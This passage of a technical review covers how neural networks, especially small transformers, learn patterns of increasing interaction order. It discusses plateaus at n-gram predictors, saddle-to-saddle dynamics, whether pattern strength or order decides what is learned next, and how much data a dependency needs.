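Their main dataset was TinyStories, divided into sequences of 128 tokens with a vocabulary of 10,000. They trained networks with two, four and six factored layers, which by the depth rule have maximum orders of 3, 9 and 33. A full value table would have 100 million entries per layer, so they replaced each table with a product of two thinner matrices of rank 400. The deeper networks reached a lower loss on real stories.

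Sampling from these networks is harder than sampling from a GPT model, which can generate text one token after another. A masked model gives probabilities for each token given all the others, and those probabilities may not be consistent with any single distribution over whole sequences. Rende and colleagues therefore used a sampler that Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick described in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (2021). It has three steps:

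1. Take a real sequence and compute its score, the sum of the logits that the model gives to the actual tokens when it masks each in turn.
2. Mask one token and draw a replacement from the model's probabilities.
3. Accept or reject the replacement with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, sequences appear in proportion to the exponential of their score.

Rende and colleagues started from 620 sequences in the test set and made 20 sweeps through each, proposing 2,560 replacements per sequence. They also made a fourth clone by sampling from a standard BERT model, which has no such limit on interaction order. In their examples, the clone from two factored layers contains the phrase "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball", while the BERT clone is mostly grammatical.

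To check whether 20 sweeps were enough, Rende and colleagues compared clones made with 20 sweeps to clones made with 70, for both the four-layer factored network and BERT. A separate transformer had very similar losses on the 20-sweep and 70-sweep clones. The researchers still call sampling the method's biggest limitation, because the clones may retain traces of the original sentences.

The scoring method also overcounts interactions. In a purely pairwise model, the link between two tokens contributes to the logit of each, so the score counts it twice. Likewise, it counts a three-way interaction three times. The sampler therefore targets a distribution whose interactions are stronger than those the model learned, but not higher in order.

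The ceiling on the order may not be exact either. Rende and colleagues normalised the activations in the factored networks to stabilise training, which involves dividing each vector by a measure of its spread. If a vector already combines several tokens, this division makes the output depend on those tokens in ways that the derivation of the depth rule does not include.

### BERT and GPT-Neo on the clones

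Rende and colleagues trained a four-layer BERT model on real TinyStories text and measured its loss on each clone throughout training. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with 1,024 sequences per batch and averaged five runs that started from the same weights.

The loss hardly changed for about the first 5,000 steps, then fell quickly. The curves for all four clones stayed together until about step 6,000 and then separated, as the table shows.

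| Source of the clone | Maximum order by the depth rule | Later progress of BERT's loss on the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Two factored layers | 3 | Little change after 10,000 steps |
| Four factored layers | 9 | Clear improvement from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, then little change |
| Six factored layers | 33 | Still improving at the end of training |
| Standard BERT | No fixed limit | Still improving at the end of training |

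An earlier version of the experiment used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 500 tokens and sequences of 64 tokens. The losses on the clones stayed close to one another for about 20 passes through the data. The losses on the low-order clones stopped improving after about 60 passes, while the loss on a clone with high-order interactions continued to fall.

Rende and colleagues also trained a two-layer GPT-Neo model on TinyStories to predict the next token, using the AdamW optimiser and batches of 128. The loss fell continuously, with no visible plateau. On the low-order clones it stopped improving within the first 500 steps, while on the higher-order clones it fell throughout training. The results were consistent across random seeds. The pattern therefore does not depend on masked prediction or on an initial plateau.

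### When learning starts and when it stops

These experiments give good evidence about the order in which a model stops improving on different kinds of interaction, but much less about the order in which it starts to learn them. A model could start learning interactions of every degree at once and still finish learning the low-degree ones first.

Suppose a model starts learning a pairwise pattern and a nine-way pattern at step 0. The remaining error on each shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of 1,000 steps for the pairwise pattern and 10,000 for the nine-way one. After 5,000 steps, the model has learned 99% of the pairwise pattern and 39% of the nine-way one. Its loss on a low-order clone would have nearly stopped falling, while its loss on a high-order clone would continue to fall for a long time, even though the model began learning both patterns at the same time.

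The four-token experiment rules out this explanation for the three-layer factored network. The loss plateaued at each lower-order approximation, and the earlier layers barely changed until the later ones had finished learning. The GPT-Neo curves have no such plateaus. The BERT curves begin with one, but it comes before the model has made much progress on any clone, so it doesn't separate the learning of one order from another.

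Overlapping curves are also only weak evidence that high-order learning has not begun. All four clones contain low-order interactions, so learning those better would lower every curve, and a little high-order learning might not be enough to separate the curves. The curves would also separate if the model learned something present in only some of the clones, even if it was not high-order.

Such differences are likely because deeper factored networks can also represent more pairwise patterns. Each squared layer adds pairwise terms with its own position weights and table, so the six-layer clone may contain links that the two-layer network could not fit. Some of the later improvement on that clone could come from pairwise links, perhaps weak or long-distance ones. The experiment does not control for distance or strength.

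The lowest-order text clone already includes three-way interactions, so the BERT and GPT-Neo results don't show whether these models learn pairs before triples. Testing that would require a clone from a single factored layer, preferably one with a separate table for each distance.

BERT's loss on the clone could stay flat even while the model was still getting better at three-way interactions. If its predictions also relied increasingly on higher-order interactions, which the clone lacks, the resulting increase in loss could cancel the improvement. Pythia's loss on bigram text rose for a similar reason when it began to use longer contexts.

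Measuring the interactions in a network's own output avoids some of these problems. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) does this for several networks and datasets, defining order by how many input variables act together. It reports that before training, when the weights are random, medium-order interactions are the strongest. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrink towards zero and the network comes to encode mainly low-order ones. High-order interactions can therefore be present from the start without reflecting anything in the data, so measuring when a network learns them requires distinguishing these random interactions from learned ones.

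## Why training stalls at simpler predictors

In the factored-attention experiment, the loss paused at the best two-token prediction and again at the best three-token prediction. Gradient descent slows down wherever the gradient is close to zero. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is exactly zero. It can be a minimum or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Near a saddle, the gradient is roughly proportional to the distance from it, so training that comes very close to one takes a long time to leave.

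### Counting n-grams within the input

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Each training sequence had its own random table of these probabilities, usually for just two or three kinds of token. Memorizing one sequence's table didn't help with the next, so the model had to estimate the probabilities by counting within the current input. These in-context n-gram statistics differ from the corpus statistics that Pythia's early checkpoints resembled, which a model stores in its weights.

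Suppose the input is A B A A B B A A A B. Six of the ten tokens are A, so an in-context unigram predictor gives A a probability of 60%. The current token is B, and A followed two of the three earlier Bs, so a bigram predictor gives A 67%. The last two tokens are A B, and A followed one of the two earlier occurrences of that pair, so a trigram predictor gives A 50%.

A two-layer attention-only transformer went through three stages on this task. It began with uniform predictions, and its loss then fell quickly to the level of the unigram predictor. The loss improved only slightly for a long period before falling quickly again, close to the lowest possible value. KL divergences confirmed that the model's predictions were close to the unigram predictor's during the plateau and moved to the bigram predictor's during the second drop.

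By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Together these steps form an induction head, which needs both layers. A one-layer transformer never made the second improvement. When Edelman and colleagues used trigram sequences and three heads per layer, the model went through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages. Models with one head per layer got no further than bigrams.

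The unigram solution seems to delay the bigram one. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains in which all tokens are equally common in the long run, which makes unigram counts useless. These models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In the factored network, by contrast, learning the pairwise part of the data made the three-way part faster to learn. A simpler solution can therefore speed up or slow the learning of a more complex one, depending on the task and the network.

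The change to the data removed the unigram signal, but it also simplified the transition table. With two tokens, equal long-run frequencies require the same probability of switching from A to B as from B to A, so the table has one free number instead of two. This simpler structure might account for some of the faster learning.

### When prediction errors cancel out

A model can make large errors and still have no gradient. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, show how this happens, starting from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Let p(s|x) be the true probability that token s follows input x, and q(s|x) the model's probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight θ is minus the average of Σ p ∂ log q, summed over the possible next tokens. Because the model's probabilities always add up to 1, Σ q ∂ log q is zero, and adding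 it changes nothing:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_s \big(q(s\mid x) - p(s\mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log q(s\mid x)}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

The first factor is the prediction error. The second is the score, which measures how a small increase in the weight would change each token's log-probability.

Now suppose that the score depends only on the last m tokens of the input. The rest of the argument has three steps:

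1. Group together all inputs that end in the same m tokens. Within a group, the score is constant, so only the group's average error affects the gradient.
2. Averaging the true probabilities over a group gives p(s | last m tokens), which is the best possible prediction from those m tokens.
3. If the model already makes that prediction, its average error in every group is zero, and so is the gradient.

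In the in-context task, the inputs in a group must also share a transition table, because the score can depend on the table too.

The additive rule from the first section gives a numerical example of the cancellation. In that rule, the coin flips a and b each shift the odds that c = 1.

| a | b | True probability that c = 1 | Bigram prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
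| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

The predictor is wrong in every row, but adjusting weights whose scores depend only on b cannot improve it, because the two errors for each value of b cancel.

Whether training stalls here depends on how the model could start using a. Suppose the model has a weight w that is added to the log-odds of c = 1 when a is 1 and subtracted when a is 0. The effect of w now depends on a, so the errors no longer cancel. Every row contributes −0.2 to the gradient, so w starts to grow at once, without a plateau.

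In a transformer, information about an earlier token passes through several matrices before it affects the output. A simple model of this replaces w with a product uv, where u copies the token and v uses the copy. The gradients are −0.2v for u and −0.2u for v. Both are zero when u and v are zero, so the bigram predictor is a stationary point. It is a saddle because the loss nearby changes by about −0.2uv, so it falls when u and v have the same sign and rises when they have opposite signs.

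If both weights start at 0.001, they grow like e^(0.2t) and take about 23 units of time to reach 0.1. By then the loss has fallen by only 0.002, so the loss curve looks flat even though the weights have grown a hundredfold.

Under the XOR rule, even the direct weight w would have no gradient. The best bigram prediction is always 0.5, so when a is 1 the errors are +0.5 or −0.5, depending on b, and they cancel on average. Training therefore stalls under XOR because of the three-way interaction itself, whereas it stalls under the additive rule because of how the network reads the earlier token. Varre and colleagues' result is about which context tokens a predictor uses, and it applies to interactions of any order.

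### A two-layer model of k-gram counting

To show that transformers can meet these conditions, Varre and colleagues built a simplified two-layer model for in-context n-grams. The first layer has n−1 heads, whose attention depends only on position. The first head copies the previous token, the second copies the one before that, and so on, each into its own part of the residual stream. The second layer attends equally to all earlier tokens whose preceding tokens match the current ones, and outputs their average. This is the n-gram count from the example above.

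Switching off some of the heads gives a predictor with a shorter context. In a k-gram predictor, the heads that copy tokens from more than k−1 positions back output zero, and the second layer's weights for reading those copies are also zero. As in the case u = v = 0, both gradients are zero, because the heads' gradient is multiplied by the second layer's weights and the gradient for those weights is multiplied by the heads' output.

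The cancellation is exact only in the limit of infinitely long inputs and infinitely large attention weights. With finite weights, the second layer also gives a little attention to places that don't match. With finite inputs, the counted proportions differ from the true probabilities. Varre and colleagues bound the size of the gradient by

$$\|\nabla L\| = \sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,O\big(\|p_k - \hat p_k\|^2\big) + O\big(T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}\big),$$

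where c is the scale of the attention weights, T is the input length, p_k is the true k-gram distribution and p̂_k is the one counted from the input. They call the k-gram solutions near-stationary because the gradient vanishes only as c and T go to infinity.

The second term shrinks very quickly as c grows, so large finite weights are enough. The input length T matters more. Varre and colleagues say the first term falls exponentially with T, but the average squared error of a proportion counted from T tokens normally falls only as 1/T. If c grows in proportion to T, the gradient still vanishes, but only as 1/√T.

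### Plateaus at the k-gram losses

Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on in-context 4-grams and compared its test loss with the losses of the four k-gram predictors. The plateaus matched the unigram, bigram and trigram losses, and the final loss matched the 4-gram loss. Two predictors can have the same loss but make different predictions, so they also examined the attention in a trigram model. This model had two heads in the first layer, and they trained it for about 16,000 steps with the Adam optimiser.

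At an early plateau, both heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, making the model a bigram predictor. One head then shifted to the token before that, and the model became a trigram predictor. The losses and attention patterns together are good evidence that the plateaus correspond to shorter n-grams.

At the bigram plateau, the trained model's spare head duplicated the other head, whereas in the main construction it is switched off. Varre and colleagues show that such duplicates can also be near-stationary. The softmax attention formula given earlier helps explain why. A head that gives 0.1% of its attention to the token two positions back has a very weak gradient for giving it more, because the gradient is proportional to that share.

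The inputs were also far from infinitely long. They had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, which left only 30 places to count what followed the 25 possible pairs of tokens, so each pair occurred about 1.2 times on average. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which predictor a transformer learns from inputs of finite length, even at the end of training. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proposes that attention also gives some weight to partial matches. The token after "C B" could then contribute to the prediction after "A B", though less than the token after an earlier "A B" would. A real trigram stage may therefore mix trigram and bigram counts.

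These results explain why training stays near a k-gram predictor once it reaches one, but not why it gets there or why n increases. Under certain assumptions, a predictor that uses any subset of the relevant earlier tokens is also near-stationary. For 4-grams, three earlier tokens matter, so there are eight such subsets, and a model that goes from unigrams to 4-grams one token at a time visits only four of them. Training could stall just as well at a predictor that uses only the token two positions back as at a bigram predictor. In these random tables, that token is on average as informative as the one immediately before the prediction.

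### Why small weights grow one at a time

Small starting weights can make training move from one saddle to the next, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues proved this in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) for networks whose output depends on products of paired weights, like uv in the example above. While the weights are tiny, each pair grows exponentially, as in the linear networks described earlier. A pair with starting size α and a gradient of size g takes about (1/g) ln(1/α) units of time to become large.

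Suppose two products have gradients of 1 and 0.5. If all weights start at one millionth, those in the first pair reach a size of 1 after about 14 units of time, when those in the second pair are still at 0.001. If all weights start at 0.01 instead, the first pair takes about 5 units, and the second has reached 0.1 by then. Smaller starting weights therefore separate the stages more clearly.

Once the first pair is large, the network quickly settles at a new stationary point, where the remaining weights are still close to zero. Another plateau begins, again lasting for a time proportional to ln(1/α). Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that at most one more product becomes large in each stage.

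For transformers with diagonal attention matrices, the theorem limits how much the rank of a matrix (the number of rank-one pieces needed to build it) can grow in each stage. At most one head's combined query-key matrix or combined value-output matrix increases in rank, and only by one.

This gives a reason for training to move from one saddle to another, but it does not show that the saddles correspond to n-grams, because a higher rank does not necessarily mean a longer context. The theorem also requires each stage to settle at finite weights, which does not always happen in cross-entropy training. The k-gram solutions of Varre and colleagues are exact only at infinite weights, so the two results do not combine into a single proof.

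Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary vision transformers and a GPT-2 language model with Adam, without restricting the matrices. They used a smoothed measure of rank to track the difference between the current attention matrices and the initial ones. The rank of this difference increased gradually during training and ended up low compared with that of the initial matrices. They didn't check which statistical patterns the models learned as the rank increased.

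Differences between heads can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues, in a general account of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, proved that a solution for a small network is also a stationary point of a larger one, for example with the extra heads set to zero. They also argued that one head in a simplified attention layer outgrows the rest if the weights start small.

The simplest illustration is a weight that grows at a rate equal to its own square. If two such weights start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second has reached only 0.04 when the first reaches 1. The network therefore behaves as if it had one head and approaches the best one-head solution. With more heads, the largest starting values tend to be closer together, so the plateaus are shorter, as simulations confirmed.

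### Which saddles training visits

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) derives the full set of stationary points, and the path training takes between them, for an attention model without the softmax function. Each input contained pairs of a vector x and a number y, linked by a linear rule that changed from one input to the next. The model had to predict y for a final x.

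If each head has separate key and query weights of rank one, the model has one stationary solution for every subset of the main directions in which the x vectors vary. With four directions, there are 16 solutions. In six training runs from small random weights, the loss fell in four steps, and its plateaus matched the predicted values. The model learned the directions one at a time, from most to least variation, so it visited only five of the 16 solutions, including the starting point.

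Merging the key and query weights into a single matrix left only two kinds of stationary point, the starting point and the best solution. The loss then fell in a single drop, even though the merged and separate versions can represent the same functions with enough heads. Plateaus at simpler solutions therefore depend on how the network divides its calculation among its weights, as well as on the task.

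The first stall in learning n-grams has a similar explanation. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer transformer trained on a single Markov chain. In this chain, the next token repeats the current one with probability λ and is otherwise drawn at random from the overall token frequencies. Because the transition table never changes, the model can store its statistics in the weights.

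When the weights are close to zero, attention is nearly uniform, and the average of a very long input barely depends on the current token. This model has no skip connection to carry the current token directly to the output. The first gradient therefore contains only the unigram part of the matrix B derived earlier. The embedding and output weights grow in that direction until the model predicts the overall token frequencies for every input.

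Chen and colleagues proved that this unigram predictor is a stationary point and that it is unstable in only one direction, which involves the attention weights. These weights then grow exponentially at a rate proportional to λ. If adjacent tokens were independent, λ would be zero and nothing would move the model away from the unigram predictor. For this model, the analysis explains why training reaches the unigram predictor and why it later leaves.

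The proof assumes infinitely long inputs and a vocabulary with one common token and several equally rare ones. In experiments with four tokens of unequal frequency, the outer weights collapsed to rank one while the attention weights barely changed and then grew, as predicted. Models with the same simplified design, trained on WikiText and TinyStories, focused on frequent tokens at first and attended to them less later. This matches the predicted attention pattern but doesn't show that the models' predictions also changed as the theory describes.

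For in-context counting, Edelman and colleagues traced the unigram stage to the order in which the layers learn. In a simplified model with two kinds of token, the first gradient step moves the second layer towards matching identical tokens. But the first layer's position weights initially grow most for the current position, which doesn't help the model find what followed earlier occurrences of a token. These weights produce unigram counts when combined with a second layer that is still nearly uniform. The weight for the previous position becomes the largest only after the second step.

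This simplified model spent much less time at the unigram stage than the full transformer did, and sometimes none. The calculation therefore helps explain the direction of early training, but not the length of the plateau. It also stops at bigrams, and Varre and colleagues leave the movement between longer n-grams as an open problem. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) used a related task with a fixed rule and found three clear stages when three groups of earlier tokens differed in importance, but only two when they were equally important.

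## Whether strength or order decides what is learned next

Language models may learn low-order patterns first simply because those patterns are usually stronger. On this view, a network always learns whichever remaining pattern would lower its loss the most, and interaction order has no effect of its own. Biderman and colleagues raise a version of this objection when they suggest that networks favour unusually common patterns, but they don't test it.

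The two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, but they predict different outcomes when a strong three-way pattern competes with a weak pairwise one. The network learns the three-way pattern first if strength decides, and the pairwise one first if order does.

Strength has to be a property of the data for the question to be meaningful. One such measure is the number of bits by which a pattern can lower the average loss, which already accounts for how often the pattern occurs. If strength meant the size of the gradient, the strongest pattern would come first almost by definition, because gradient descent changes weights fastest where the gradient is largest. We would then miss any effect that order has on the gradient. For example, the XOR rule can lower the loss by a full bit, but an attention-only model that starts from zero gets no gradient from it.

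### Learning from three groups of earlier tokens

The best evidence for the role of strength comes from Yüksel and colleagues, who designed a task with adjustable strengths. The vocabulary has 50 tokens, and the next token depends on the previous 12. These form a near group (1 to 4 positions back), a middle group (5 to 8) and a far group (9 to 12). With tokens as one-hot vectors, the logits for the next token are

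$$z = A_{\text{near}}\,\bar x_{\text{near}} + A_{\text{middle}}\,\bar x_{\text{middle}} + A_{\text{far}}\,\bar x_{\text{far}},$$

where each x̄ is the average of the four vectors in a group and each A is a fixed matrix. The matrices are random rotations or reflections, scaled by 28.9, 17 and 10, so each group affects the logits 1.7 times as strongly as the next one back.

Yüksel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on 9,000 sequences from this process. The table shows where the heads attended during training.

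| Training step | Attention of the three heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | All heads spread their attention evenly |
| 60 | All heads focus on the near group, with some attention left on the middle group |
| 300 | Two heads focus on the near group and one on the middle group |
| 1,000 | Each head focuses on a different group |

The model's predictions changed in the same order. They were first close to what the true formula gives with only the near group, then to what it gives with the near and middle groups, and finally to what the full formula gives. The model therefore learned what each group implies for the next token at about the same time as it learned to attend to that group.

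These stages differ only in strength and position, not in interaction order, even though the predictors use 4, 8 and 12 previous tokens and so resemble progressively longer n-grams. Each group adds its own term to the logits, and each term is a sum of contributions from single tokens, so every interaction in the task is pairwise.

### Changing the strengths, positions and amount of data

In the main experiment, the nearest group is also the strongest, so distance could explain the order of learning. Yüksel and colleagues therefore made the farthest group the strongest. The model still learned the groups in order of strength, and the stages were generally easier to see. This run also used groups of different sizes, so it changed more than the distances, but it shows that the model doesn't have to learn the nearest tokens first.

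They varied the strengths in a simpler version of the model that contained little besides attention. When each group was 1.5 times as strong as the next, the model learned in three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages were less distinct. When all groups were equally strong, there were only two stages. The model learned one group first and then the other two together, and random differences in the starting weights determined which group came first.

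Differences in strength therefore decide which group the model learns first and how clearly the stages separate. They do not explain all of the staging, since the model still learned one group first when the strengths were equal. The heads all move towards the same group at first, and they can separate only if they differ at least slightly. When Yüksel and colleagues gave all the heads identical starting weights, the model learned one group and never progressed, because identical heads receive identical updates.

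With fewer training sequences, the loss on new data reached its minimum before the model had gone through all the stages. With 600 sequences, the model concentrated on the two strongest groups and gave little weight to the third, even after it had begun to overfit. The stages also appeared when the model received new sequences at every step, so limited data didn't cause them.

### Why the strongest group comes first

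To explain these results, Yüksel and colleagues analysed gradient flow in a simplified version of the task, where each group has a single position, the tokens are independent random vectors, and the loss is the squared error. Each head has a value matrix V and gives a share s_k of its attention to position k. The pattern at position k has strength m_k and direction V*_k, and the directions are orthogonal.

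Training starts with V at zero and equal attention to all T positions. At first,

$$V(t) \approx \frac{t}{T}\sum_k m_k V^*_k, \qquad s_k(t) \approx \frac1T + \frac{t^2}{2T^3}\big(m_k^2 - \overline{m^2}\big),$$

where the bar marks an average over all positions. The value matrix moves first and picks up each pattern in proportion to its strength. Attention then grows most where the value matrix is already useful, which brings in the strength a second time. At a ratio of 1.7, the m² term for the strongest position is about 2.9 times that for the next and 8.4 times that for the weakest.

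The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. If all the heads are identical, the strongest pattern keeps its lead until they attend only to its position. Each of the h heads then supplies 1/h of its effect.
2. Heads that start almost identical stay close to this path for a limited time, which is longer the smaller their differences are.
3. Once the heads have learned the strongest pattern, only the weaker patterns still contribute to the error. A head that has begun to move towards the second-strongest pattern goes on to learn it fully.
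4. While that head still gives some attention to the strongest position, its changing value matrix adds an unwanted term to the output. The other heads cancel this term by learning its negative, which fades as the head finishes moving.

The temporary negative weights also appeared in a simplified transformer trained on the original task, which is good evidence that the analysis captures more than the order of the stages. But the proof treats each stage separately. For the move to the second pattern, it assumes that the other heads adjust much faster than the moving one. It also assumes that the moving head starts with a small bias in the right direction and never returns to the strongest position. All the patterns are linear in the inputs, so the proof does not cover patterns of different orders.

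Strength has a similar effect in the linear-attention model from the previous section, where the network learns the directions in which the inputs vary one at a time. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation in which the weight v for a direction with variance λ grows at a rate proportional to λ²v². Starting from v₀, the weight takes a time proportional to 1/(λ²v₀) to become large, so a direction with half the variance takes four times as long. In linear networks, half the strength only doubles the time. When Gangavarapu and colleagues repeated examples that the model tended to learn late, the model learned the directions at a more even pace.

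### Copying and induction in one task

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, analysed a task whose two parts do differ in interaction order. The input is a list of L random numbers, and the model has to produce two outputs:

$$y_{\text{copy}} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,x_{L-2}, \qquad y_{\text{induction}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\sum_s x_s\,\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\big(w_*^2\,x_L\,x_{s-1}\big).$$

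Wang and colleagues call the first output a 4-gram component because it depends on one of the last three numbers. It only copies that number, so the interaction is pairwise. The second output imitates an induction head. It averages earlier numbers, giving the most weight to those whose predecessor has a large product with the current number. Since it combines three input numbers, it includes interactions of order four. The constant α sets the relative weight of copying.

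The model has two attention layers. Wang and colleagues trained the first layer alone until each position held a copy of the previous number, then trained only the second layer, which has one head for each output. They proved that this second part of training has four phases:

1. The loss on copying falls by at least 99%, while at least 99% of the induction loss remains.
2. The induction loss stays on a plateau.
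3. The induction loss falls to 1% of its plateau level.
4. Both losses approach zero.

The length of the plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L}{w_*^2}\,\ln\frac1\sigma,$$

where σ is the size of the starting weights. The logarithm comes from the way the weights enter attention. The copying head's attention scores are proportional to a single position weight, which has a substantial gradient even when it is tiny. The induction head's scores contain the product of a query weight and a key weight, which grow exponentially from σ, like the paired weights in the previous section. Until they are large enough to matter, the head outputs little more than a plain average. Reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the plateau.

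The factor (1+α)²L reflects the share of each component. Raising α from 1 to 3 shrinks the induction output, which makes the plateau four times as long. A longer input also shrinks the output, because an average of many random numbers tends to be close to zero. At the start of training, the induction loss is smaller than the copying loss by a factor of roughly α²L.

Both factors are related to interaction order but distinct from it. The induction rule needs attention that depends on the tokens, which a standard transformer computes from a product of query and key weights. The architecture could therefore delay learning of the higher-order component even if the two components were equally strong. The theorem doesn't establish whether this happens, because its higher-order component is also much weaker, and it doesn't cover values of α close to zero, where copying would be the weak component.

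Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, updating both layers together. The position weights grew first. The query and key weights grew slowly, then roughly exponentially, and the loss left a plateau as they did. This supports the part of the theory about how weights enter attention, but doesn't show which text patterns the model learned at each point.

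### A test that varies only the order

A clean test would change the interaction order while keeping the strength fixed. The four-token experiment by Rende and colleagues does not do this, because they do not make the gain from each order equal.

The XOR example can be adapted to test whether strength or order decides what is learned next. The two coin flips, a and b, stay the same, and one of the rules in the table determines the third token. The additive rule comes from the first section, and the other two include enough random errors to match its strength.

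| Rule for the third token | Probability of the more likely value | Context tokens used | Interaction order | Possible fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a | 79.4% | 1 | 2 | 0.27 bits |
| Additive | 90% if a and b match, 50% if they differ | 2 | 2 | 0.27 bits |
| XOR | 79.4% | 2 | 3 | 0.27 bits |

A single model would train on equal numbers of strings from each rule. Each rule should have its own set of tokens, so that the tokens in a string identify its rule. Using a separate marker instead would add another token to every interaction.

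The main comparison is between the additive and XOR rules, which use the same number of context tokens at the same distances, occur equally often, and can reduce the loss by the same amount. If only strength matters, the model should learn both at the same time. If it learns XOR later, the delay must come from interaction order. Comparing the copying and additive rules would show whether a second context token causes a delay by itself.

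Researchers could then make the XOR rule more reliable until the model learned it as early as the additive one. The extra bits required would measure how much strength compensates for one additional order, allowing for both to matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar trade-off, in which a network adopts a more complex pattern only when it improves prediction enough to justify the added complexity.

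### Published results at equal strength

Theory suggests that order does matter when strengths are equal. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared two functions of d independent inputs:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, a "staircase" of equally strong terms
- z₁z₂z₃z₄, the last term alone

At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with a product of k relevant inputs is at most about d^(−(k−1)/2). With 100 inputs, this gives 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the four terms. The network learns z₁ first, which makes z₁z₂ easier to learn, and so on up the staircase. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the staircase takes about d steps (100 here) and the single product about d³ (a million). *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) derives a similar decline for transformers learning parity, the generalization of XOR to more than two inputs. The gradient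 signal shrinks by the same factor with each added input.

The closest experiment is by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer network without attention on strings of 32 bits to report both the value of one bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd (their parity). Both rules were perfectly reliable and both answers were evenly balanced, so each rule gave exactly one bit of information about its answer. The network learned to report the single bit almost immediately but took much longer to learn the parity. Strength cannot explain the delay, because it was equal for the two rules. However, the parity rule also used more inputs, and the network was not predicting a sequence.

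Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a small GPT-style transformer to compute the parity of half its input bits. With new examples at every step, the model learned the parity of five bits out of ten within 10,000 steps, but failed with six bits out of twelve. Both rules were perfectly reliable, so they were again equally strong. The input length also changed, but this seemed to matter less, since adding irrelevant bits to a four-bit parity usually had only a small effect.

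Paren also combined one perfectly reliable parity with five simpler patterns that were each right only 60% of the time. When the parity was complex enough, the transformer failed to learn it even after 100,000 steps, although it was worth a full bit and each simpler pattern was worth only 0.03 bits. Strength alone therefore does not decide what is learned next.

These results come from classification tasks, and no published experiment appears to have made an equivalent of the additive and XOR comparison in a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers rarely manipulate training data at realistic scales because of the cost. Testing the three rules might be affordable, though, since a training team could insert them into ordinary text as short strings of otherwise unused tokens and measure the loss on each rule at frequent early checkpoints.

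## How much data a dependency needs before it can be learned

Any finite text contains patterns that arise by chance, so a network cannot learn a dependency until it has enough text to distinguish the dependency from those patterns. Dependencies that involve more tokens or longer distances usually require more text, so the amount of data can also affect the order in which a network learns them.

Suppose two words each make up one token in a thousand. If they were unrelated, the first would come directly before the second once in every million pairs of adjacent tokens. Suppose it actually does so twice as often. A text of 10,000 tokens would usually contain no examples at either rate. In 100 million tokens, the expected counts are 100 at the chance rate and 200 at the true rate, with random variation of only 10 to 14, so the dependency is obvious. Three words this common would appear in a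 given order once in every billion triples by chance. If they also appear together twice as often as chance predicts, reaching expected counts of 100 and 200 takes 100 billion tokens, a thousand times as much text.

A dependency can take a lot of data to learn even when examples of it are common. The XOR text has only eight possible strings, and counting them would show within a few dozen examples that four never occur. A network trained by gradient descent doesn't keep these counts and has to find which combination of inputs matters, which can take far more data.

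### Searching for a direction in many dimensions

In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) calculated how long the search takes for statistics of different orders. Their data are lists of d numbers in two classes. One class is Gaussian noise, and the other differs from it along a few hidden directions, including u and v. Along u, the values vary more than noise does, which shows up in the covariances. Along v, they cluster around two points instead of forming a bell curve. Bardone and Goldt rescaled the data so that the variance along v is the same as for noise, which makes the fourth cumulant the lowest-order statistic that reveals v.

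A single neuron has to find these directions, using a new example at every step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. Write α for the overlap between its weights and the direction it is looking for, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly at right angles, so α starts at about 1/√d, or 0.1 when d is 100. Early in training,

$$\dot\alpha_u \propto \alpha_u, \qquad \dot\alpha_v \propto \alpha_v^3,$$

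because the loss depends on α_u squared and on the fourth power of α_v. Growing from 1/√d to a fixed size takes a time proportional to ln d in the first case and to d in the second.

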